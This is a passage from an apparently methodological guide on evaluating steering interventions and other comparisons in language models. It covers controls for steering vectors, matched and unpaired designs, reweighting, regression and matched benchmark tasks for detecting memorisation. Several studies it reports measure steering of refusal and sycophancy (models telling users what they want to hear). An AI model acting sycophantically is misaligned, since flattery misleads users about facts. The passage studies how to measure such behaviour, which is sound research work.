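Averaged across AXBENCH's two models and four layers, prompting scored 0.894 out of a maximum of 2, LoRA (which trains a small set of extra weights) scored 0.615, and SAE features scored 0.165. Wu and colleagues acknowledged that the SAE score was low partly because the feature labels came from an automatic system that often missed abstract concepts. A feature with the wrong label can score zero even when steering with it works perfectly.

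Jørgensen and Hansen tested whether better labels would help. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag each post with topics such as "baseball", and looked for SAE features that were active on posts with a given tag. They discarded features that scored low on a measure of steering ability and kept the 50 best feature-tag matches. For each match, they generated replies to 20 instructions at 20 strengths. They used some of the instructions to choose the strength and the rest to score it.

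On several forums, SAE features scored about as well as AXBENCH's published figure for LoRA, but prompting still scored higher. Jørgensen and Hansen claim in their subtitle that SAEs can outperform simple baselines, but their comparison with LoRA is unpaired because they did not run LoRA on their own concepts. Their concepts, layers and SAEs all differed from AXBENCH's. Prompting, which they did run, scored higher on the new concepts than on the old ones, possibly because the labels were simpler. LoRA might have improved too, so the apparent tie could be due to the different mix of concepts.

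The comparison with prompting is better matched because both methods used the same labels and instructions. SAE features expressed the concept in the output nearly as well as prompting did under the new labels, but clearly less well under the original ones. Easier labels alone would not explain the narrower gap, because prompting used them too.

Their other tests suggest that the choice of feature mattered more than tuning the strength. Steering with 100 random features under the original labels gave scores close to AXBENCH's. Features from their selection process did better than random ones even under the original labels. They say AXBENCH applied one strength to all features, but Wu and colleagues describe choosing it separately for each concept, so tuning per feature was not new.

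The selection process also changed which concepts the test covered. Wu and colleagues fixed their list of concepts first. When they used labelled examples to look for a better feature for each concept, the average SAE score fell slightly, to 0.157. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only concepts for which they had found a promising feature. Their scores therefore estimate how well SAEs steer towards concepts that SAEs represent clearly, which is narrower than how well they steer towards any concept a user names. Running LoRA on the same concepts would make the comparison matched, but the concepts would still have been chosen to suit SAEs. The approach may also not work on other models, since Jørgensen and Hansen could not steer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct well with the SAEs available for it.

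## Testing whether a matched difference is about meaning

When two arms run on the same cells at equal strength, a difference in their scores comes from the interventions or from sampling noise. Even if it comes from the interventions, the intended meaning may not be the cause. Suppose a steering vector for weddings raises a judge's wedding score by 3 points. The vector may represent the idea of a wedding, but it could produce the same score by making all text more sentimental, or by disturbing the model so much that it produces only a few stock stories, some of which contain weddings.

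### Subtracting the effect of a control

A control intervention, such as a random vector, can rule out some of these explanations. The researcher runs it as another arm on the same cells. If *a* is the real intervention, *k* the control and 0 the unmodified model, the *difference from control* in cell *c* is

[*Y*<sub>a</sub>(*c*) − *Y*<sub>0</sub>(*c*)] − [*Y*<sub>k</sub>(*c*) − *Y*<sub>0</sub>(*c*)]

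If the wedding vector raises the score by 3 points and a random vector raises it by 1, the difference is 2 points. The unmodified model's score cancels out, as it does in any comparison of two arms, unless the outcome has no direction, such as whether an answer changed. The researcher then has to count how many answers in each arm differ from the unmodified model's and subtract one count from the other.

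A single random vector might happen to point towards weddings, so researchers draw many. A random vector is as likely to come up as its exact opposite, so effects that reverse with direction tend to cancel when the scores are averaged over the draws, leaving the effect of pushing the model at all. The spread of the scores shows how far a random direction can move the score by chance.

### Four controls and what they rule out

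| Control | What it keeps the same | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction of equal length | Length of the added vector | Any push of this size would work |
| Shuffled labels | Example texts and method of building the vector | The texts or the method cause the effect, whatever the labels |
| Random direction with equal KL on unrelated text | Overall disturbance to the model | Any equally disruptive push would work |
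| Paraphrase | Share of the prompt that changes | Any rewording would work |

Shuffling labels is a control for *contrastive steering*, in which researchers average the difference in activations between paired examples, one that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't. For the control, they swap the two members of each pair with probability one half and average the differences again.

In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) tested contrastive steering against all of these controls except paraphrase. The study covered four models with seven or eight billion parameters and seven behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Raj chose layers and strengths on one set of questions, then tested the resulting 109 settings, unchanged, on new questions. Each question had two possible answers, and the outcome was the probability the model gave to the one showing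 the behaviour. Steering moved this probability in the intended direction by an average of 0.124 (interval 0.105 to 0.144). The average shift for each control, with 20 draws per setting, was 0.003 or less.

The near-zero averages are weaker evidence than they look. Random and shuffled vectors are as likely to push one way as the other. About half of the settings also steered away from the behaviour, so a disturbance that always raised the score would count as a gain in one half of the settings and a loss in the other. It is more informative to ask how often the real vector beat the top of a control's range, which Raj set at the 97.5th percentile of the draws. Adding up the results for the four models, it did so at 105 of the 109 settings against random vectors of equal length, 92 against random vectors with equal KL, and 79 against shuffled labels. (Raj treats these counts as descriptive,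 because 20 draws are too few to locate that percentile well.)

So at 30 settings, shuffled vectors came close to the real vector or beat it. Half of these settings were on Llama 3.1. That could mean the labels mattered little there, but the control itself may also be flawed, as a later example shows.

### A random change to a model's architecture

Researchers can also use a random-direction control for changes made before training. *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery* tests one such change to attention heads. A head's output is a weighted sum of value vectors, one from each of the current and earlier tokens. The change removes the part of the output that lies along the current token's value vector, while the control removes the part along a fixed random direction.

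*Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery* reports 24 training runs of a 50.9-million-parameter model, with three arms and eight paired seeds. Each run used about 400 million tokens. The outcome was the model's loss on unseen text in nats, where lower is better.

| Comparison | Average difference in loss | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| Designed change minus unchanged model | −0.0029 | 0.0023 |
| Random change minus unchanged model | +0.0011 | 0.197 |
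| Designed change minus random change | −0.0040 | 0.0018 |

Claiming that the direction matters requires the last row. The other two rows are not enough, because one change can be significant and the other not even when the two barely differ. With the same variability between seeds, a random change that lowered the loss by 0.0015 would also have missed significance, with a *p*-value of about 0.08.

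The advantage is small, equivalent to a 0.4 per cent reduction in perplexity, and it may have another cause because the two changes differed in more than meaning. The designed direction changes with each token, while the random one is fixed. Each run also learned how much to remove, and in the later layers the random arm on average learned to add its direction instead. Removing the part along an earlier token's value vector would be a closer control, as the researchers note. They also ran eight seeds per arm instead of the planned twelve. Because the outcome was prediction error, the experiment shows that the choice of direction affected training, but not that it affected what the model's text means.

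### Rewording as a control for prompt changes

If the intervention is an edit to the prompt, the natural control is a harmless edit of the same size. *Compared to What?* applies this to 919 medical exam questions in which the patient's gender should make no difference to the diagnosis. It compares swapping every gendered word with having a language model reword one sentence, which changes about the same share of tokens.

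With an eight-billion-parameter model, swapping gender changed 14.9 per cent of the answers and rewording changed 14.1 per cent (*p* = 0.272). With a 70-billion-parameter model, the figures were 7.4 and 6.0 per cent (*p* = 0.038). Without the rewording control, the smaller model would seem twice as sensitive to gender as the larger one. But only the larger model shows a detectable effect of gender beyond that of rewording, a difference of about 13 questions out of 919.

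If the harmless edit used as a control changes too little text, it will make the real edit look important. In a separate test with 100 patient descriptions, rewording 5 per cent of the tokens changed the answers to two treatment questions in 5 or 6 per cent of cases, and rewording 60 per cent changed them in 13 or 14 per cent. The researchers saw the same problem when they reanalysed an earlier study of how gender and writing style affect medical advice. Several style changes had significant effects when compared with adding one irrelevant sentence, but only 5 of 120 tests were significant when the comparison was with rewording of matched length, all for emphatic language in the smaller model.

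Asking the same question repeatedly is an even weaker control. In 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edit changed the answers more than repeated sampling did, but in 12 of those 14 it did not change them significantly more than rewording did.

One of the two main objections to using paraphrases this way is that rewording a medical case can change its meaning, for example by making a symptom sound less serious. The control is then too strict, and a real effect of gender may fail to exceed it. The researchers accept this, and say a null result means only that the effect is indistinguishable from that of rewording. They also checked that the method can detect an obvious effect. When they asked "Is this patient male?", swapping gender changed 87 per cent of the smaller model's answers, 84 percentage points more than rewording did.

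The other objection is that a count of changed answers ignores their direction. If gender swaps always moved answers towards a less serious diagnosis, while rewording moved them at random, the two counts could be equal despite a clear bias. A signed measure records the direction. In a test on 4,472 short biographies of professors and nurses, changing the person to a woman lowered Qwen3-32B's log-odds of answering "professor" by about 0.5. The share of changed answers was only 0.7 percentage points higher than with rewording, because the model was usually too confident for a shift of 0.5 to change its answer.

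### Shuffled vectors that resemble the real one

Luo and colleagues found a problem with shuffled labels when they tested a vector for reducing sycophancy in Qwen3-14B. They compared it with 960 control directions, 320 each of three kinds, and scaled every direction to the same KL on neutral prompts. Over 128 items, the real vector raised the model's preference for the non-sycophantic answer by 4.23 logits. The alignment column below uses the cosine between a control direction and the real vector, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

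| Control direction | 95th percentile of effects | Draws that beat the real vector | *p*-value | Draws with cosine above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 0% |
| Random, within the eight main directions of the activations | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 7.8% |
| Shuffled labels | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.016 | 25.3% |

The vector failed against shuffled labels at the threshold of 0.01 that Luo and colleagues had set in advance. This is weak evidence that the labels had little to do with the effect, because the shuffled vectors that did well closely resembled the real one. A quarter of the shuffled vectors pointed within 60 degrees of the real vector, and the four that beat it all had cosines above 0.80 with it. Among the shuffled vectors, the rank correlation between cosine and effect was 0.94.

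The reason lies in how shuffling works. Swapping the two members of pair *i* reverses the sign of their difference, *d*<sub>i</sub>. Let *p*<sub>i</sub> be the part of *d*<sub>i</sub> that lies along the real vector. The shuffled vector is an average of *n* differences with random signs, so its part along the real vector has a typical size of rms(*p*<sub>i</sub>)/√*n*, where rms is the root mean square. Its total length is about rms(|*d*<sub>i</sub>|)/√*n*. The cosine is the ratio of the two, so √*n* cancels and the cosines have a standard deviation of about

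*A* = rms(*p*<sub>i</sub>) / rms(|*d*<sub>i</sub>|)

If each difference is 5 units long, for example, and 3 of those units lie along the real vector, *A* is 0.6. Adding more pairs shortens the average before rescaling but does not reduce its typical alignment with the real vector. For this vector, *A* was 0.606 and the cosines had a standard deviation of 0.577. Luo and colleagues repeated the calculation for 21 combinations of model, layer and example set, using two related Qwen models. The share of shuffled vectors with a cosine above 0.5 ranged from 15 to 48 per cent.

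The *p*-value is still valid. If the labels carried no information, the real vector would be just another shuffled draw, and it would rank this high about 1.6 per cent of the time. That reasoning depends on including every possible labelling, so discarding the aligned draws would break it. But an effect can be specific even if the real vector doesn't beat the shuffled ones, because some of those point largely in the same direction. This leakage could also explain some of the 30 settings where Raj's vectors failed to stand out.

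Random directions have the opposite weakness. They were almost at right angles to the real vector, so they were easy to beat. Control directions with a cosine of only about 0.3 to the real vector had 73 per cent of its effect, so the comparison with random directions cannot show that this exact vector is special. The comparison does measure general disturbance. Random directions raised the score by an average of 1.12 logits, or 26.5 per cent of the real effect, which was 3.11 logits larger. Luo and colleagues recommend publishing *A* and the distribution of cosines alongside any test against shuffled labels. Both can be computed from the saved activations without running the model again.

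### Changing the answer labels

A vector can outperform every random direction and still represent something other than the intended meaning. In a multiple-choice test, a vector built from examples whose target answer is always C might represent the target's meaning or just favour the letter C. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) separated these two possibilities by keeping the vector fixed and reassigning the letters on the same test items.

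Their main dataset describes behaviour that is taboo, normal or expected depending on the context. They built vectors for four models with A = taboo, B = normal and C = expected, using three contrasts, such as taboo to expected. They then reassigned the letters and measured whether each vector raised the score of the target's old letter or of the letter that now had the target's meaning. In the table, T, N and E stand for taboo, normal and expected. The effects are changes in log-likelihood margins, averaged over models and contrasts, after subtracting the effect of random vectors of equal length.

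| Meanings of A, B, C | Effect on the old letters | Effect on the meanings |
|---|---|---|
| T, N, E (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| E, T, N | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| N, E, T | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| N, T, E | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| T, E, N | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| E, N, T | 3.19 | 0.02 |

With the original letters, both explanations predict the same result, so the effect of 4.63 can't distinguish between them. After every reassignment, the effect on the old letters was larger than the effect on meaning. When all three meanings changed letters (the second and third rows), the vectors on average pushed the models away from the intended meaning. The positive effects on meaning in the other rows are harder to interpret because one meaning keeps its letter in each, so a vector that acts only on letters can still seem to act on meaning.

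Until this point, each letter had always appeared in the same row. To separate the effects of letter and row, Gao and colleagues crossed the six assignments with six row orders and three sets of labels (A/B/C, X/Y/Z and 1/2/3), which gave 108 versions of each test item. In all four models, the vectors' effects depended more on a label's place in its sequence than on its row. A vector built to favour C also favoured Z and 3, though less strongly. In Qwen, however, the effect on meaning was larger than the effect on labels.

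The point at which activations are taken to build the vector seems to matter. Gao and colleagues took them just before the answer, after the model had read the options. When they instead used activations from the end of the scenario, before the options, the effect on letters fell by 98 per cent. They also isolated the part of each vector that acts directly on the model's choice between letters. This part made up 15.4 per cent of the vector's squared length and produced 96.3 per cent of the effect on letters.

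Not every steering vector behaves like this. On a second dataset of social judgements, the effect on meaning was larger under all five reassignments. Randomising the target's letter while building the vector, as Tan and colleagues did, should also help. The result varies by model and dataset, so researchers have to run the test on each vector they want to make claims about.

### Applying the vector where the model already succeeds

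A vector that repairs a reasoning failure should do little harm to the answers the model already gets right. Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, tested this with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which had to judge whether one statement follows from another or contradicts it. The model always answered "entailment", meaning the statement follows. It correctly inferred "Bob is a friend of Alice" from "Alice is a friend of Bob", but also inferred "Alice is married to Alice" from "Alice is married to Bob".

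A steering vector built from the model's successes and failures raised its accuracy on contradictions from 0 to 100 per cent. Yuan and Vlachos then applied the same vector to 500 questions where "entailment" was correct. Accuracy fell from 99.6 to 40.4 per cent, and the model wrongly answered "contradiction" 298 times. McNemar's test gave a *p*-value below 10<sup>−12</sup> because almost every change was in the same direction.

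Two further results suggest that the vector changed the final label and not the reasoning. Adding it only at the answer token still corrected all the contradictions, while adding it only during the reasoning before the answer corrected none. On three other reasoning tests, adding a constant to the label's logit gave exactly the same accuracy as the vector.

Yuan and Vlachos write that no steering strength restored the contradictions without damaging the other answers. Yet their table lists perfect accuracy on the full benchmark at strengths from 0.25 to 1, and a collapse only at 1.5, the strength they used. If those weaker runs steered every question, they fixed the failure without the damage. That still wouldn't prove that the reasoning improved. If the model already leaned slightly more towards "contradiction" on the questions where that was the correct answer, a constant bias of the right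 size would also give perfect accuracy.

Their controls show an extreme case of the problem with shuffled labels. A vector built from shuffled successes and failures also "corrected" every contradiction. Nearly all successes were entailments and nearly all failures were contradictions, so any two mixtures of them differed mainly in the answer label. Random vectors of the same length had no effect. A researcher who used only random vectors as controls would have called the steering specific without learning that it was specific to the answer label.

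This test needs questions that the model answers well before steering, and Yuan and Vlachos set the threshold at 95 per cent accuracy. Qwen-3.5-9B answered only 45.2 per cent of the entailment questions correctly, and its own steering vector raised that to 74.2 per cent. The vector pushed towards "entailment", the correct answer to all of those questions, so the rise does not mean that it passed the test.

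Luo and colleagues used a similar idea for sycophancy. For each of 64 facts, they wrote one prompt in which the user asserts something false and one in which the user is right. They tested two models and scored the answers in two ways. The anti-sycophancy vectors improved the score for wrong users in all four combinations of model and scoring method, which is the result a paper would normally report. But the score for correct users fell in three of the four. A vector that makes a model contradict its users, whether or not they are right, would produce this pattern, and prompts with only wrong users would not reveal it.

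### From answer choices to written replies

All of these tests can still give a different answer once the model writes freely. When three people rated replies to the mirrored prompts, DeepSeek-V2-Lite stated the correct fact 17 points more often to wrong users after steering, and 3 points more often to correct users. Qwen3-14B improved by only 2 points for wrong users and not at all for correct ones. Yet Qwen had the only combination that passed the mirrored test on answer scores, and DeepSeek had failed on both scores. (A limit of 64 tokens cut off nearly all of the replies, so a correction that came later would not have counted.)

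Gao and colleagues found similar disagreements with published vectors for two Llama-2 models. The refusal vector greatly raised the score of the refusing answer in multiple-choice questions but did not increase refusals in written replies. The sycophancy vector lowered the multiple-choice score but made written replies more sycophantic. The vectors were applied at different strengths in the two formats, which may explain part of the disagreement.

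Steering in the opposite direction is a cheap control that works for both formats. If the vector's meaning causes the effect, reversing the vector should reverse the effect. In Luo and colleagues' test on answer scores it did, from +4.23 to −3.90. Raj ran the same check on written replies, with a judge that did not know the arm and scored each behaviour from 0 to 4:

| Behaviour | Steered away | Unsteered | Steered towards |
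|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only sycophancy moved in both directions as intended. Steering towards hallucination and steering away from it raised the score by the same amount, which looks more like general disturbance than an effect of the vector's meaning. With only the "towards" arm and the unsteered model to compare, the rise of 0.22 would have looked like a success.

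## What to do when the cells cannot be identical

In a matched grid every arm runs on every cell, but that is impossible for some comparisons. Two sparse autoencoders may have few features in common, and a live user sees only one version of a product at a time. An unpaired comparison can be the right design in these cases, but the researcher then has to control for differences between the cells in some other way.

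### Why some arms cannot share cells

Feature 512 of one sparse autoencoder has no special relation to feature 512 of another, because shuffling an autoencoder's features doesn't change what it computes, as Paulo and Belrose (2025) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They paired the features of two autoencoders one-to-one to maximize the average cosine similarity. They counted a feature as shared if it got the same partner whether they compared the directions that detect features or the directions that rebuild the activation, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in both cases. Two autoencoders that differed only in their random seed shared 42 per cent of their features on Pythia 160M, a small model, and 30 per cent on Llama 3 8B.

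Comparing only the features that have partners would not give a random sample of features. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the same GPT-2 activations. By a looser matching criterion, the average feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs, but many reappeared in nearly all of them and a smaller group in almost none. Deleting features from the stable group harmed the model's predictions far more than deleting four times as many from the unstable group. Keeping only matched features would therefore favour those that matter most to the model's predictions, which may also be the easiest to steer with.

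Human raters create a different problem, because one output can affect how they judge the next. *Human Evaluation of Creative NLG Systems* (2021) warns that a mediocre system's text may get much better marks when it appears beside a bad system's. Practice and fatigue also change a rater's scores over a session.

Sometimes old outputs cannot be regenerated. Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, kept the replies they got from commercial models but cannot reproduce them exactly, because they queried the models without a fixed seed. Matching is still possible in this situation, because a new method can run on the old prompts. It fails if nobody saved the prompts, or if the new method needs access to a model that its owner has withdrawn.

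### Sharing prompts, judge and strength

The best remedy is to match every factor that the arms can share. Jedryszek and Crook (2026) did this in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* for two autoencoders trained on Pythia-70M, one in the usual way and the other with a penalty on large weights, which they hoped would make different seeds learn the same features. They drew 300 features at random from each. They report no per-feature pairs because the autoencoders came from separate training runs, so their feature numbers don't correspond. Matching features by similarity would have left most of them out. The penalty shrank about 90 per cent of features to nothing, leaving 1,699 in use compared with 16,384 without it, so at least 14,685 features in the autoencoder trained without the penalty could not have had a partner.

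Both arms used three prompts per feature, the same judge (GPT-5.1) and steering vectors of the same length. This design assumes that the shared settings mean the same thing in each arm, and that the sampled features represent the ones the claim is about. The second assumption needs care here because the judge relied on a language model's description of what each feature was supposed to do, and not every feature received a valid one. All 300 features from the ordinary autoencoder did, but only 185 of the 300 from the penalised one did. Jedryszek and Crook dropped the other 115 and state that their result is conditional on a valid description. The first row below is their result, and the other two follow from their counts.

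| What is counted | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Successful outputs, described features only | 57 of 900 (6.3%) | 72 of 555 (13.0%) |
| Successful outputs, undescribed features as failures | 57 of 900 (6.3%) | 72 of 900 (8.0%) |
| Expected successes if every feature in use steered one output | about 1,040 | about 140 |

The first row is relevant to a user who picks features by their descriptions. The significance test treats the three outputs from each feature as independent, but the result would remain significant after a correction, because the *p*-value would be about 0.015 even if all three outputs always agreed. In the second row, the gap is 1.7 points with a standard error of at least 1.2, so it could easily be due to chance. The third row is relevant to someone who wants to steer towards many different concepts, though some of the 1,040 would probably duplicate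 each other.

The comparison also doesn't show why the penalty helped. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from a smaller dictionary, and suggest testing an ordinary autoencoder with the same number of features in use.

A researcher could recover matched cells by fixing a list of concepts and finding the best feature for each one in each autoencoder. That would measure how well each autoencoder can steer toward the listed concepts, which is a different estimand from how well its typical feature steers.

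### Assigning cells to arms at random

If each cell can go to only one arm, the arm should be chosen at random. Random assignment balances the arms on average, including on properties that nobody recorded. The comparison also requires that one cell's assignment doesn't affect another cell's score, and that the arms don't lose different kinds of output afterwards.

Unpaired comparisons are less precise. In the earlier 200-cell example, a researcher limited to 200 outputs would get a standard error of 4.1 points by running both interventions on the same 100 prompts, and 7.0 points by splitting 200 prompts at random between the interventions.

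For human readers, *Hierarchical Evaluation Framework* (2023) recommends varying the order of outputs, or limiting the evaluation to one judge per system if order effects seem likely. With two readers and 100 prompts, it is better for the first to read method A's outputs on prompts 1 to 50 and method B's on the rest, while the second does the reverse. Neither reader then sees the same prompt twice, and each reader's strictness affects both methods equally. Shuffling the order within each reader's set deals with fatigue.

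Companies usually randomise by user when they test a live product. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) instead assigned versions of a software agent to conversations, so one person could use several versions. This allows some comparison of versions within the same user, provided that a bad experience with one version doesn't change how the user rates the next.

Random assignment makes the users comparable, but a model can change what they ask next. Li (2026), in *When Both Sides Adapt*, gives a constructed example in which 100 users of an old model and 100 users of a new one all start by asking for a routine email. Both models produce a usable draft 90 per cent of the time, but the new model's drafts are more often excellent, and an excellent draft encourages the user to ask for something difficult. Users with an unusable draft leave. These are the second requests:

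| Model | Routine requests | Difficult requests | Success on routine | Success on difficult | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 80 | 10 | 90% | 30% | 83.3% |
| New | 10 | 80 | 90% | 70% | 72.2% |

The new model is at least as good on both types of request but trails by 11.1 points overall. Li separates the effect of performance from the effect of the mix. On the old model's mix of requests, the new model would lead by 4.4 points, but the shift towards harder requests lowers its success rate by 15.6 points. Kitagawa's formula, which uses the average of the two mixes, gives +20 and −31.1. The live result correctly estimates how often users succeed at what they choose to attempt. To learn which model is better at the same requests, the company should compare first requests only, report results by type, or replay saved requests through both models.

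Randomisation also supports only comparisons within one experiment. In *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), Microsoft's Copilot developers report that the first phase of a redesign reduced output tokens by 58.93 per cent and the second raised them by 20.98 per cent. Because the two phases used different controls, the developers decline to estimate a cumulative effect, such as the reduction of about half obtained by multiplying the two results.

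### Stratifying before sampling

A researcher can *stratify* by sorting the available cells into types and drawing a fixed number of each type for each arm. Suppose half of all prompts are easy and half are hard. As in the earlier example, method A succeeds on 80 per cent of easy prompts and 20 per cent of hard ones, while method B succeeds on 85 per cent and 25 per cent. With 100 outputs per arm from simple random sampling, the difference in success rates has a standard error of 7.1 points. Drawing exactly 50 easy and 50 hard prompts for each arm lowers the standard error to 5.6 points, because the mix of easy and hard prompts can no longer differ between arms by chance.

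Stratification requires the researcher to know each cell's type before sampling and to draw at random within types. To produce an estimate for all prompts, the researcher also needs to know the true share of each type. Poor labels reduce the gain in precision but don't introduce bias, so stratification is safer than any correction made after sampling.

The types should not depend on anything that the intervention changes. For example, if a training penalty works by removing rarely active features, comparing two autoencoders' features within bands of activity would remove part of the effect under study. Activity may seem a sensible basis for the types because Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features were active less often than stable ones (on 0.18 per cent of tokens, against 0.44 per cent). Sorting steered outputs by length or coherence has the same problem. The prompt's topic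 and the unmodified model's score on the prompt are safer choices.

### Reweighting both arms to one mix

If the outputs already exist, the researcher can still give both arms the same mix of prompts by weighting the outputs. In the earlier audit, 80 of A's 100 outputs came from easy prompts but only 20 of B's did, and A led by 68 per cent to 37. To give easy and hard prompts equal weight, the researcher counts each of A's easy outputs as 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 of an output and each hard one as 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and swaps these weights for B.

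- **Method A:** 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 20 = 50 per cent
- **Method B:** 0.5 × 85 + 0.5 × 25 = 55 per cent

After reweighting, A's 31-point lead becomes a 5-point deficit. The standard error of the reweighted difference is 6.8 points, compared with 5.6 if the auditor had stratified, because half of A's score now depends on 20 hard outputs and half of B's on 20 easy ones. The 95 per cent interval runs from A being 18 points behind B to 8 points ahead. Reweighting has removed the false lead, but this audit is too small to show that B is better.

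Both arms must contain some outputs of every type. The method also assumes that the two arms' prompts within each type are equally difficult on average. If A's "easy" prompts were easier than B's, some of the composition difference would remain. Li warns about broad categories for this reason. If an analyst put routine and difficult emails in a single "writing" category, the two models in Li's example would appear to have received the same mix.

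This method, usually called *post-stratification*, also helps when prompts drop out. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) rewrote benchmark prompts in the styles of different people, but some prompts produced no valid rewrite. The researchers grouped the original prompts into ten difficulty levels, using the average score of all the models tested, and weighted each level by its share of the original set. This corrects for losing more hard prompts than easy ones, but it assumes that the lost prompts would have scored like the surviving ones at the same level.

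The researcher also has to choose the common mix. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) tried three mixes, all fixed in advance, on MMLU, a test covering 57 academic subjects: equal weight per subject, weight by number of questions, and double weight for 23 scientific and quantitative subjects. The choice changed the scores of the 15 models but not their ranking. Similarly, B beats A by 5 points on any mix of easy and hard prompts, but in the earlier three-prompt example the winner depended on the weights.

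### Adjusting by regression

Sorting outputs into types becomes impractical with many variables. If a researcher wants to account for difficulty, length, topic and format together, some combinations will have no outputs in one of the arms. Regression fills the gaps with a formula, such as

score = *a* + *b* × (1 for method A, 0 for method B) + *c* × difficulty + *d* × length

The coefficient *b* estimates the difference between the methods on prompts with the same difficulty and length. In the easy-and-hard example, a regression on method and prompt type gives *b* = −5 points, the same answer as reweighting.

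Regression needs the same assumption about unrecorded differences as reweighting, and also needs the formula to be right. If all of A's prompts have fewer than 100 words and all of B's have more than 200, no data show how either method performs on the other's prompts, but the formula will still produce an estimate by extending a straight line across the gap.

Regression adjustment can also change the estimand without the researcher noticing. Suppose method A has 90 outputs from easy prompts and 10 from hard ones, method B has 50 from each, and the gap between the methods differs by prompt type. An ordinary regression on method and type gives the easy-prompt gap 79 per cent of the weight because that gap is measured more precisely. To avoid this, the researcher can let the estimated gap *b* vary by type, predict both methods' scores for every prompt in a chosen mix, and average the differences.

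### Pairing benchmark tasks with similar tasks

Another option is to pair each unit with a similar one, as medical researchers do with patients. Yang and colleagues used this approach to test whether models do better on SWE-bench Verified, a public benchmark of 500 real software bugs, than on comparable work outside it, as they might if they had memorised the benchmark during training. Each bug is either in the benchmark or outside it, so no task can appear in both arms.

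They chose 200 benchmark tasks and looked for controls among 5,172 bug fixes from the same software projects (repositories). Each control had to come from the same repository as its benchmark task, have been merged within a year of the benchmark fix, and differ by at most one changed file and 200 words of bug description. The researchers scored the remaining differences in merge date, description length and fix size. An algorithm then paired tasks within each repository to minimise the total score, using each control at most once. One task had no acceptable control. The researchers completed the matching without seeing any model's answers.

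The model read each bug description and named up to three files that needed changing. In 63 of the 199 benchmark descriptions and 57 of the controls, the text gave away a correct file. Yang and colleagues removed both tasks in any pair where either did so, which eliminated 98 pairs. They also removed one pair whose two tasks concerned the same bug. These are the results for the remaining 100, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets and gaps in percentage points:

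| Model | Benchmark | Control | Gap, equal weight per pair | Gap, equal weight per repository |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 71% | 61% | +10.0 (−3.0 to 23.0) | +10.9 (−11.6 to 33.4) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 64% | 57% | +7.0 (−7.0 to 21.0) | +8.1 (−7.9 to 24.0) |

The pairs came from ten repositories of very different sizes, and giving each repository equal weight raised both estimates by about one point. It also made GPT-4.1's interval much wider, partly because that calculation uses ten repository averages instead of 100 pairs. The weighting mattered more for a secondary measure, whether the model's first guess was correct. GPT-4.1's gap on that measure was +16.0 points (interval 2.0 to 30.0) when each pair had equal weight, but it fell to +13.8 when each repository had equal weight, and the interval then included zero (−5.1 to 32.8).

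Yang and colleagues decline to attribute the gap to memorisation, and that caution would be justified even if the intervals had excluded zero. The controls were public before GPT-4.1's training cutoff, so the model may have seen them too, which would make the gap too small. But people had selected the benchmark's tasks for clear descriptions, which could produce a gap without any memorisation, and the matching did not measure clarity. Removing the revealing pairs also changed the population, since the remaining benchmark descriptions averaged 172 words and the excluded ones 328.

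### What an unpaired report should disclose

Readers can check an unpaired comparison only if the report includes:

- the sampling rule for each arm, including who or what chose the cells and whether they did so before seeing outputs
- the number of outputs and the average score for each type of cell in each arm
- every exclusion, with its reason and the number of outputs it removed from each arm
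- the raw scores, with labels for the prompt, feature or user that each came from

*From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) reports a live test of a customer-service assistant in which users were assigned to two arms, with 1,328 in one and 1,346 in the other. The share of turns in which the assistant offered to connect the user to a human fell from 9.56 to 2.49 per cent. The paper explains that its rates count every turn of conversation from those users, so readers can tell that a user who wrote 50 messages counted ten times as much as one who wrote five. With raw scores labelled by user, readers could recalculate the result with equal weight per user.

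Yang and colleagues account for every exclusion in a second test, in which the models tried to reproduce the actual code changes. Of the 199 pairs, 18 gave away part of the answer, 1 contained the same bug twice, and 7 had replies that were cut off. In another 131, at least one of the two fixes had no line of code distinctive enough to score. That left 42 pairs, and readers can see from the breakdown that the scoring rule caused most of the losses. The remaining pairs may therefore have had unusually distinctive fixes, which could be easier to recognise as memorised or harder to reproduce.
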